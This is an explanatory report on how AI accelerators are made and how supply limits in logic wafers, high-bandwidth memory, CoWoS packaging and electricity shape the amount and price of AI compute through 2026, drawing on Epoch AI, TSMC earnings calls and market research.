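# Semiconductor supply scenarios and access to AI compute

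## What goes into an AI chip, and what counts as access to compute?

AI compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, by processing large amounts of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and both run on accelerators, which are chips that do many such operations at once. Operators install them by the thousand in data centres. At several steps in the production of accelerators and their parts, one to three companies supply nearly the whole world, and most of the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. An earthquake, a blockade or an export rule that affects a handful of sites could therefore change the supply of AI compute everywhere.

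### From design to data centre

The B300, which Nvidia also calls Blackwell Ultra, is a useful example because it and its successor, Rubin, make up most of Nvidia's output in 2026. Nvidia is an American company that designs chips and has other companies make them. Its strong position in design is easy to overstate. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a survey of concentration in each layer of AI supply, gives one firm about 86% of the accelerator market. That can hardly be a share of computing power, since Google's own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), account for about a fifth of the world total, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Google splits the design work with the chip company Broadcom. Google sets the TPU's architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and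 places the orders with the factory (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

Nvidia sends its finished design to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others). TSMC prints the circuits on round silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A B300 contains two logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Each is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, roughly 850 square millimetres. Together they hold 208 billion transistors, according to Nvidia. A very fast link between the dies lets software treat them as a single processor.

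The processor needs a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of ordinary memory dies stacked right beside the logic. The B300 has eight stacks of twelve dies each, which together hold 288 gigabytes. Nearly all of the world's HBM is made by SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron. Their shares can change quickly, and Samsung's rose from 15% of revenue to 33% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

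Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with thousands of short, densely packed wires that connect them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. A foundry with spare wafers but no CoWoS line therefore cannot make a B300.

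Contract manufacturers assemble and test the final products. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet for this work, and describes a supply chain still mainly in Asia but expanding in the United States and Latin America. The usual large product is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 B300s and 36 general-purpose processors. Each B300 can draw 1,400 watts, so the 72 in a rack can draw about 100 kilowatts. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips, so running one rack takes about 200 kilowatts.

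| Step | Main suppliers | Home of the suppliers | Market share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms | Mostly United States | 74% together | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Wafer fabrication, all foundry work | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% | TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) |
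| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, South Korea, United States | 50%, 33%, 18% | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% | Akimitsu |

The fabrication row needs the most care. TSMC's 72.5% is its share of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which includes cheap chips for televisions and power supplies. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects only 44% for TSMC in 2026, because the research firm IDC defines the market more broadly, including companies that manufacture their own designs. For leading-edge logic, the processor silicon made with the densest processes in volume production, Akimitsu reports 92% in Taiwan, but that figure comes from a 2021 source. Intel and Samsung put 2-nanometre devices on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Other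 companies can therefore manufacture at the finest scale, but this has made little difference for accelerators so far, because TSMC fabricates the logic wafers for the four leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

### Process nodes, lithography and yield

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" once referred to a physical length on the chip but are now more like model numbers, so transistor density is a better way to compare nodes. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia reports that the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits about 113 million. Chips with denser transistors can do more arithmetic in the same area of silicon, and usually use less energy per operation.

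Density depends on lithography. A fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, etches away the exposed or unexposed parts, and repeats this for dozens of layers. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Newer machines, which only ASML sells, use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres and can draw much finer lines in one pass. A fab without EUV can still make fairly dense chips by splitting one layer's pattern over several DUV exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Each additional exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so output falls while costs and the risk of error rise. SMIC works this way because it cannot buy EUV machines.

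Some dies always come out faulty. Yield is the share that work, and it falls as dies get larger, for a simple reason: a speck of dust ruins the die it lands on, and a big die is a bigger target. If defects fall at random with density *D* per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area *A* escapes them all is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*).

At an illustrative density of one defect per ten square centimetres, a 400 mm² die has a 67% chance of being free of defects, and an 850 mm² die has a 43% chance. Real yields are better than the formula gives, because defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a damaged block and sell the rest of the die. Larger dies still have lower yields, though, and this matters most on an immature process. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 accelerator to two of about 400 mm² in the 2026 one, and Epoch AI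 thinks yield was the likely reason. At the defect density above, the smaller die raises yield from 51% to 67%. With three times as many defects, yield rises from 14% to 30%, which more than doubles the usable silicon from each wafer.

Packaging has its own yield. A B300 package combines two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each of those ten parts had a 99% chance of attaching properly, about one package in ten would fail, and the manufacturer would usually lose the expensive working parts in it.

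### Counting unlike chips

B300s, TPUs and Huawei chips differ in performance, so analysts convert them to a common unit before adding them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines one H100-equivalent (H100e) as the peak rate at which an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs 8-bit operations. These operations store each value in eight binary digits; using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 peaks at 2 petaFLOPS (2 million billion operations per second) in this format and a B300 at 5, so one B300 is 2.5 H100e. B300-equivalents use the newer chip as the unit instead, so 20 million H100e are 8 million B300-equivalents.

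The conversion to H100e can give different results depending on the method. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies operations by bit width instead of fixing the format at 8 bits. The two methods agree for most chips, because halving the width doubles the speed. The B300, however, runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, and would be worth 3.75 H100e on its 4-bit figure. Two careful totals can differ by half for this reason alone.

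Peak performance also leaves out much that matters to users, probably most importantly memory bandwidth. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly, and its arithmetic units may sit idle until the data arrive. The H100 and the later H200 have the same logic die, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has more and faster memory, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, rates it better for inference. Memory bandwidth can also change how chips compare on price. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip of 2026, and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

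Performance also depends on networking. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips that need one another's results, so a slow network leaves them idle part of the time. Nvidia's rack connects 72 accelerators into one high-speed group, while Huawei, whose chips are weaker, connects 384. Software also affects how much of their peak performance chips reach in practice, and Nvidia's CUDA is far more mature than Huawei's CANN. An H100e total is therefore a decent measure of the amount of hardware, though it only roughly indicates how much work that hardware will do.

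### Produced, installed, owned, rented

Four quantities go by the name of "compute", and arguments about access often slide from one to another.

The first measure of compute is the number of chips produced. Designers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number installed was lower, because a delivered chip can't run until it has a building, power and cooling. About 16 million H100e were running at that date if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took roughly three months in early 2025 and weeks by the end of the year, which supports the higher estimate. However, the delay between a recorded sale and a running chip may be longer, because Nvidia may record the sale before the cloud company receives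 the chip.

The installed stock of chips already running is also distinct from the annual flow of new ones. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100e in 2026 (by the bit-width method, which gives a higher count), more than all designers had sold before then. With growth this fast, a country's share of the stock is a poor guide to its share next year. A halt in production would leave existing data centres running but remove most of the compute that buyers were counting on.

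Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about 5 million H100e, but it divides this among its AI laboratory (Google DeepMind), its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.6 million H100e for DeepMind, about a third of what Google owned. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, owned very little compute but used about 1.7 million H100e. The error ranges overlap too much to tell which laboratory had more, but a laboratory can clearly be among the largest users of compute while renting most of it.

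These roles can all be separate even within a single data centre. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing capacity equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of it to a competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic therefore has the compute, although the chips are in Memphis and belong to xAI.

A country can also host chips that it cannot use. AI and non-AI data centres together used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015 (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). If Colossus 1 stood outside Dublin under the same contract, Ireland would host and power 300,000 H100e, but an Irish university could not run any jobs on them. If an Irish company had instead signed Anthropic's contract for the machines in Memphis, Ireland would have the use of all the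 chips without hosting or owning any, for as long as the contract ran and the American government allowed it. Tallies of computing power by country miss this difference when they count machines by location. They are also incomplete. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, preferably with probabilities. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and 6% at the extremes of its confidence intervals. Events can prove this forecast wrong. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, which its author need not think likely. IFP calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if no American AI chips reached China,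 and less than four times as much if Washington approved exports of the B30A, a smaller relative of the B300. These two figures cannot both come true, and each is useful only for asking what would follow if its assumptions held.

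## What limits how many AI chips can be made?

Every forecast or scenario for AI compute assumes some number of new chips. To make them, manufacturers need logic dies, packaging capacity and HBM together, and a surplus of one cannot replace a shortage of another. Output in any period is therefore the smallest of three quotients:

chips = min(*W*/*w*, *P*/*p*, *H*/*h*)

*W* is the supply of logic wafers, and *w* is the fraction of a wafer that each finished chip uses. *P* and *p* are the same quantities for packaging wafers, which hold the interposers. *H* is the supply of HBM and *h* is the amount each finished chip uses, both in gigabytes. The amounts per chip have to include waste, because faulty dies and failed packages use up supply without producing finished chips.

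### The rule applied to the B300

Most of the figures needed to apply the rule come from the methodology behind Epoch AI's data on chip components. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the B300's, excluding a 3 mm rim. Epoch AI estimates that 50–85% of dies made on advanced processes work. If two-thirds work, one wafer supplies 40 good dies, enough for 20 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of chips survive packaging with the older version of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer with the newer version that the B300 needs. If 90% survive, as an illustration, the wafer yields 18 finished chips.

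The two dies and eight memory stacks of a B300 cover a rectangle of roughly 52 by 55 mm. About 16 of these packages fit on a packaging wafer, and about 14 of them work. The memory in a failed package is lost too, so each finished chip uses an average of 320 GB of HBM, although it contains only 288 GB.

| Component | World supply, fourth quarter of 2025 | B300s per unit of supply | Most B300s possible |
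|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 5 nm family | 640,000 | 18 per wafer | 11.5 million |
| CoWoS wafers | About 200,000 | 14.4 per wafer | 2.9 million |
| HBM | About 750 million GB | 1 per 320 GB | 2.3 million |

Memory runs out first, so 10% more memory would have allowed 10% more chips in that quarter, while a second CoWoS plant would not have allowed any more. This result depends on the price of memory, because Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars ($11.2 billion for the quarter) and the table converts it to gigabytes at an assumed $15 each. At $12 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent 930 million GB, and memory and packaging would run out together.

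The number of chips also depends on how much memory designers put in each one. More memory makes a chip more useful, but a fixed supply of HBM is then enough for fewer chips. The B200, the B300's predecessor, has the same two-die layout but only 192 GB of memory. The same HBM would have been enough for 3.5 million B200s, so packaging capacity would have run out first, at 2.9 million.

The rule can also be used to check annual claims. For example, one forecast of HBM supply for 2026 is 30 billion gigabits, or 3.75 billion gigabytes. That is enough for at most about 13 million chips with 288 GB each, or 11.7 million if one package in ten fails. If the forecast is right, a plan that needs 20 million such chips in 2026 is impossible, however many logic wafers TSMC can make.

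### From packaging to memory, 2024–2025

Actual output is a mix of many chips, and Epoch AI's dataset estimates how much logic, packaging and memory Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It infers chip sales largely from company revenue, then multiplies them by the components in each type of chip. Because manufacturers use components before a chip is sold, the model counts logic demand ten weeks before the sale, and packaging and memory demand eight weeks before. It also adds chips that didn't appear in sales. For example, Nvidia wrote off 600,000–700,000 H20s, a chip it made for China, after the US restricted their export in April 2025, and it reportedly had another 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year.

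Supply is harder to estimate, because TSMC publishes neither its wafer count for each process nor its packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates the wafer counts by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. For the fourth quarter of 2025, $8 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 per wafer gives 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI then scales this up to a world total by assuming that TSMC has 90% of the capacity. Epoch AI's wafer counts for TSMC are 4–13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a research firm. For CoWoS, Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year and draws straight lines between them. For HBM, it estimates total market revenue by dividing a supplier's revenue by its market share, then checks the yearly totals against Micron's figures of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

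By this method, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity from about 39,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025, and the four designers' share fell to 83–86%. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth.

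Much of the change happened because newer chips use more memory. An H100 has 80 GB and a B300 has 288 GB. Some of the American designers' larger share also came from memory that Chinese companies could no longer buy after American export rules cut off most Chinese purchases of HBM in December 2024.

A share close to 100% is good evidence of a shortage, but the quarterly figures are uncertain. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated demand for packaging was so close to estimated supply that the four designers used more than existed in many runs of Epoch AI's simulation. When the share is 84%, the remaining sixth includes other companies' chips and errors in the estimates, so it doesn't measure idle capacity. Industry reports described stocks building up in the older version of CoWoS in mid-2025 while the version for Nvidia's newest chips was still scarce.

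Logic limited AI chip production less than HBM and CoWoS did. The four designers took only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together. TSMC's fabs were busy, but an AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker, without waiting for a new fab. The supply of logic for AI chips was therefore fairly elastic, meaning that it could rise with demand or price, even though the total supply of wafers was not. Designers had little room to outbid other buyers for HBM and CoWoS, because AI chips already took most of the output.

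In its methodology, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, while in a shorter analysis it estimates over 90%. The difference is probably due to timing. The shorter analysis compares the chips of 2025 with packaging capacity eight weeks earlier, when TSMC had fewer lines, which gives a supply of 580,000–625,000 wafers. The figures in the methodology imply about 645,000 for the calendar year. If the designers used 560,000 wafers, they used 87% of the larger supply, or 93% of the midpoint of the smaller range. The same kind of shift explains most of the difference in logic, where one page gives 10% and the other 12%.

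Spending on components more than doubled in a year, and HBM accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase.

| Four designers' spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic wafers | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Circuit boards, power parts and other items | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

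### Several shortages at once in 2026

In 2026, leading-edge logic became scarce for AI chips too. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) explains that AI chips were moving from 4 nm to 3 nm before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved to 2 nm, so both groups needed 3 nm wafers at the same time. Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC at 3 nm. Designers also settle most chip designs one to three years ahead, so few could have switched foundry quickly even if a rival had been ready.

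C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, called the gap between demand and supply "very big" on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July. An analyst had suggested that demand for 3 nm and finer processes exceeded TSMC's supply by 30–50%, but Wei would not give a number. Part of the new demand came from general-purpose processors, which use the same leading-edge processes as accelerators. Data centres need more of these processors to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps).

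Memory production now also uses leading-edge logic capacity. An HBM stack sits on a base die that manages data traffic, and TSMC lists these base dies among the products that use its 3 nm process. A 3 nm wafer can therefore be used for accelerators or for the base dies in their memory, so *W* and *H* in the rule are no longer fully independent.

The packaging shortage seems to be easing, but some customers still can't get their chips packaged. Cortex Advisory (2026), a research firm, cites TrendForce figures in which TSMC's CoWoS capacity reaches 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and the shortfall narrows from about 20% to 10%. But Wei said in July that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's competing technology because it would help TSMC sell more logic wafers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the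 semiconductor supply chain*, also reported in July that shortages at TSMC were pushing work to other foundries and packaging companies.

Nvidia's Rubin uses HBM4, the next generation of memory, and in June 2026 Nvidia approved all three major suppliers for it. Cortex Advisory cites early estimates that SK Hynix will supply 60–70% of Rubin's memory and Samsung 20–30%. It argues that a place on Nvidia's approved list now matters more than production capacity. This persuasively explains which memory maker gets the business. Approval also affects the total number of chips, because HBM that fails Nvidia's tests adds nothing to *H* for Rubin. But with all three suppliers approved, capacity should again be the main limit.

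Shortages of cheaper parts can also stop production. TrendForce names T-glass, a glass fibre cloth that keeps package substrates (the small boards beneath the chips) from warping, and the substrates themselves. TSMC reported shortages of chip testers and of the simple chips that regulate power in data centres. On TSMC's October call, an analyst added ABF, an insulating film used in substrates, and the lasers that send data between machines as light. The scarcest input limits output, so each of these parts is another possible limit. The limits also differ between companies, because each has its own supply contracts. Nvidia bought T-glass, substrates and memory early, while Google secured some components late and the resulting shortages held back its growth.

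### How fast each limit can move

Building a new fab is the slowest remedy. Wei told analysts on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that construction takes two to three years and that reaching full production takes another one to two. A fab for a new process takes even longer, because the technology has to be developed first. Wei said the whole sequence takes five to seven years for A14, the generation after 2 nm.

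TSMC had usually stopped expanding a process once its capacity reached the original target, but it made an exception for 3 nm. A fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan in 2028. By October, TSMC had added another in Tainan for the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of the October call. None of the four fabs could add to output in 2026.

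In the meantime, TSMC is getting more wafers out of existing fabs and converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work. Converting machines is much quicker than building fabs, but it mostly moves capacity from one process to another. The B300 is made on a process in the 5 nm family and Rubin on a 3 nm process, so with converted machines TSMC can make more Rubins but fewer B300s or other 5 nm products.

Packaging capacity has grown faster. Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. Packaging plants also cost less. Advanced processes take 70–80% of TSMC's capital budget for 2026, while packaging, testing, mask making and some other items share 10–20%. Other companies, including Amkor, SPIL and Intel, can take some of the overflow.

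All of these expansions need machines. In June, Wei said that equipment for advanced chips was scarce because toolmakers lacked parts (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that the company foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion because it had planned with its toolmakers well in advance. This is probably true of machines that TSMC has already ordered, but it gives little assurance that a company deciding to expand now can get the machines it needs.

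EUV machines are a particular concern because only ASML makes them. An analyst on the July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028. That would be too late for most of the 3 nm fabs that TSMC plans to open by then. Memory makers need the machines too, and the HBM shortage is so severe that some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. Such offers speed up memory production, but while ASML's output is fixed, each machine that goes to a memory fab leaves one fewer for logic fabs.

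HBM output has risen quickly, with quarterly sales growing from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025. Memory makers have good reason to be careful about expanding further, because a glut caused heavy losses across the industry in 2023 and a new fab may open after a boom has ended. Customers have offered to pay for production lines, probably because doing so would take some of that risk off memory makers. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

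TSMC has similar doubts about its customers' orders. Wei believes each customer is honest about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth", since every company plans to win business from the others. TSMC therefore plans for less than the total. It still raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years combined. Part of the increase will cover higher machine prices rather than extra capacity.

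In October 2026, TSMC raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. It had spent $40.6 billion in the first three quarters. To reach $60 billion, the bottom of its budgeted range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth, more than the $15.7 billion it spent in its highest quarter so far that year. Late deliveries of machines might explain the slow spending, though payments for large projects are uneven anyway.

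### When electricity becomes the limit

The number of new chips operators can switch on is the smaller of the number delivered and the number that newly available power can support. Each B300 needs about 2.8 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so one gigawatt of data centre capacity can run roughly 360,000 of them.

Under the memory forecast above, manufacturers could make 11.7 million B300s in 2026. Running them all would take about 33 gigawatts of new power capacity. If the world connected only 20 gigawatts that year, about 7 million could run and more than 4 million would sit unused until more power was available. Electricity would then limit usable compute, even though factories were still short of memory.

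TSMC's statements suggest that this had not happened by late 2026. On the January earnings call, TSMC's management said that the large cloud companies had planned their power supply five to six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's Chinese page on the call (*台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). Management was more worried about electricity in Taiwan, where most of the fabs are. By October, TSMC was sending its own teams to check construction and power at American data centres, and 张 quotes Wei as saying that the cloud companies were well prepared.

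This evidence is helpful but one-sided, because cloud companies compete for TSMC's wafers and so have an incentive to say that their sites are ready. Inspections are better evidence than these assurances, but they covered only the United States, and TSMC has published no figures from them. A growing stock of delivered chips that nobody had switched on would be a clearer sign that power had become the limit. CoreWeave's faster installation during 2025 suggests the opposite for that year.

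Local power shortages can occur much earlier than a global one. If Ireland has no spare electricity, a cloud company can send the same chips to Texas, provided it has a site there and export rules allow it. Even a global power shortage would not end demand for new chips. A B300 does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 and uses twice the power, so an operator with a fixed electricity supply could increase its compute by about a quarter by replacing H100s with B300s.

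### Capacity forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Forecasts of chip capacity can seem to disagree more than they do because they measure different things. The 2025 forecast from SEMI, the trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, covers processes of 7 nm and finer across all companies and uses. TSMC's projections cover only its own processes, and TrendForce's best-known figures are for CoWoS.

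| Forecast | What it counts | Growth | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI, June 2025 | All capacity at 7 nm and finer | 982,000 wafers a month in 2025, 1.16 million in 2026, 1.4 million in 2028 | Chipmakers carry out the expansions expected in mid-2025 |
| TSMC, 2026 | TSMC's 2 nm family | About 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, since raised | Customers' product plans hold and machines arrive on time |
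| TrendForce, April 2026 | TSMC's CoWoS capacity | Over 60% by 2027 | TSMC expands as planned, and other packagers take overflow |

SEMI's forecast that the whole industry would spend a little over $50 billion on advanced equipment in 2028 now looks too low. TSMC alone planned to spend about $42–51 billion on advanced processes in 2026, though the comparison is imperfect because TSMC's figure includes buildings and higher machine prices. Wei also said in July that TSMC planned to expand 2 nm capacity faster than the 70% a year it had shown customers earlier in 2026. At 70% a year, capacity would nearly triple in two years.

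Forecasts of packaging capacity differ even for the near future. Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000–110,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of 2026, while Cortex Advisory cites TrendForce figures of 120,000–140,000. At 14.4 B300s per wafer, the lowest and highest of these figures would allow about 16 million and 24 million chips a year. Predictions of AI compute in 2028 that rely on a CoWoS forecast therefore start with a large uncertainty about capacity in 2026.

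None of the three forecasts gives a figure for 2030. Extending SEMI's growth rate of about 14% a year would give roughly 1.8 million wafers a month, but output in 2030 is much less certain than in 2028. Nearly all the logic wafers of 2028 will come from fabs that already exist or are under construction, whereas companies can still decide in 2027 to build fabs that will produce wafers in 2030. TSMC has not given a capital budget for 2027, and 张 reports analysts' estimates from $75 billion to $90 billion. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but would not rule out a dip before then, which could lead TSMC to delay some of its plans.

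The share of advanced wafers that goes to AI chips may affect AI compute more than the total number of wafers. SEMI forecasts that advanced capacity will grow by 43% between 2025 and 2028. If AI chips kept their 2025 share of about 10%, their supply of logic wafers would also grow by 43%. If their share rose to 30%, that supply would more than quadruple with the same total capacity, as long as packaging and memory kept up and phone and PC makers gave up the wafers.

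## Who gets compute, and at what price, when chips are scarce?

Most users of AI compute rent chips by the hour or pay a company like Anthropic for a model's answers, rather than buying chips. The extra cost of a memory shortage therefore passes through the chip designer, the server maker and the cloud company before it reaches these users, and each company can absorb some of it or add to it.

### From memory to an hour of compute

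TSMC and the memory makers have set prices differently during the shortage. In June 2026, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that the company would not be able to meet demand for a long time, but that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). Memory makers have charged as much as buyers will pay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes contract prices for ordinary server memory in early 2026 as heading for four to five times their level a year earlier.

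Each finished B300 uses up 320 GB of HBM, which costs $4,800 at the earlier assumption of $15 per gigabyte. According to Epoch AI, HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, which suggests that a B300's components cost about $7,200. If Nvidia sells the chip for $40,000, the remaining $32,800 has to pay for research, software and testing, and a good deal of it is profit. The rest of the server adds almost as much again to the price per chip. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) cites a retailer's quote of $600,000 for a system with eight B200s and networking, or $75,000 per chip.

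An operator has to recover that $75,000 from rent. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) spreads the purchase price over the machine's life, adds electricity, and arrives at $1.89 an hour for an H100. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) also counts maintenance and the hours when a chip earns nothing. Neither formula includes interest, which matters a great deal to companies that build with borrowed money. With interest included, the cost of a rented hour is

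*C* = (*L* + *M* + *E*) / (8,760 × *u*)

where *L* is the yearly loan repayment, *M* is maintenance, *E* is electricity and *u* is the share of the year's 8,760 hours for which a tenant pays. The example below assumes that:

- the B300 server costs the same $75,000 per chip as the B200 system;
- the operator borrows the full price at 7% and repays it in equal yearly instalments over five years, after which the machine is worth nothing;
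- maintenance costs 3% of the purchase price a year;
- each chip draws 2.8 kilowatts all year, including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour;
- tenants pay for 80% of hours;
- the server holds $4,000 of ordinary memory per chip, in addition to the HBM;
- buildings, staff and the operator's profit cost nothing.

| Case | Server price per chip | Cost of a rented hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
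| Starting point | $75,000 | $3.21 | – |
| HBM costs 50% more; buyers pay only the extra cost | $77,400 | $3.30 | 3% |
| HBM and ordinary memory both cost 50% more; buyers pay only the extra cost | $79,400 | $3.38 | 5% |
| HBM costs 50% more; Nvidia keeps its percentage markup on components | $88,300 | $3.73 | 16% |
| Memory costs the same; the operator borrows at 15% | $75,000 | $3.79 | 18% |

A 50% rise in memory cost adds between 3% and 16% to the cost of an hour of compute, depending mostly on how sellers set their margins. The low end is probably too optimistic. When memory prices jumped in January 2026, server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis.

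Interest rates can affect the cost of compute more than memory prices do. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% interest on nearly all its existing debt, but that buyers of its newer bonds want 15–16%. In the example, that increase in the interest rate adds more to the cost than a 50% rise in the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would, even if Nvidia kept its full markup.

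During a shortage, though, rents can move far from costs. One-year rents for H100s rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, although the memory in those chips had been paid for long before. Expensive memory pushed rents up mainly by holding back new supply, since some operators delayed or abandoned projects when server prices jumped. By early December 2026, B200s rented for $8.92 an hour on an index from Ornn, a company that tracks rental deals. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says a cloud company can recover its investment in about nine months at such prices. Nine months of uninterrupted rent would bring in about $58,600, enough to pay for a $40,000 chip, but recovering the full server cost of $75,000 per chip would take closer to a year.

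### Rental prices for the H100, 2023–2026

The H100 has the longest price record of any current AI chip. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of two price measures. One is a composite of market prices that gives the most weight to the large cloud companies. The other is the range of the middle half of prices in one-year contracts.

| Period | Composite, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
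|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

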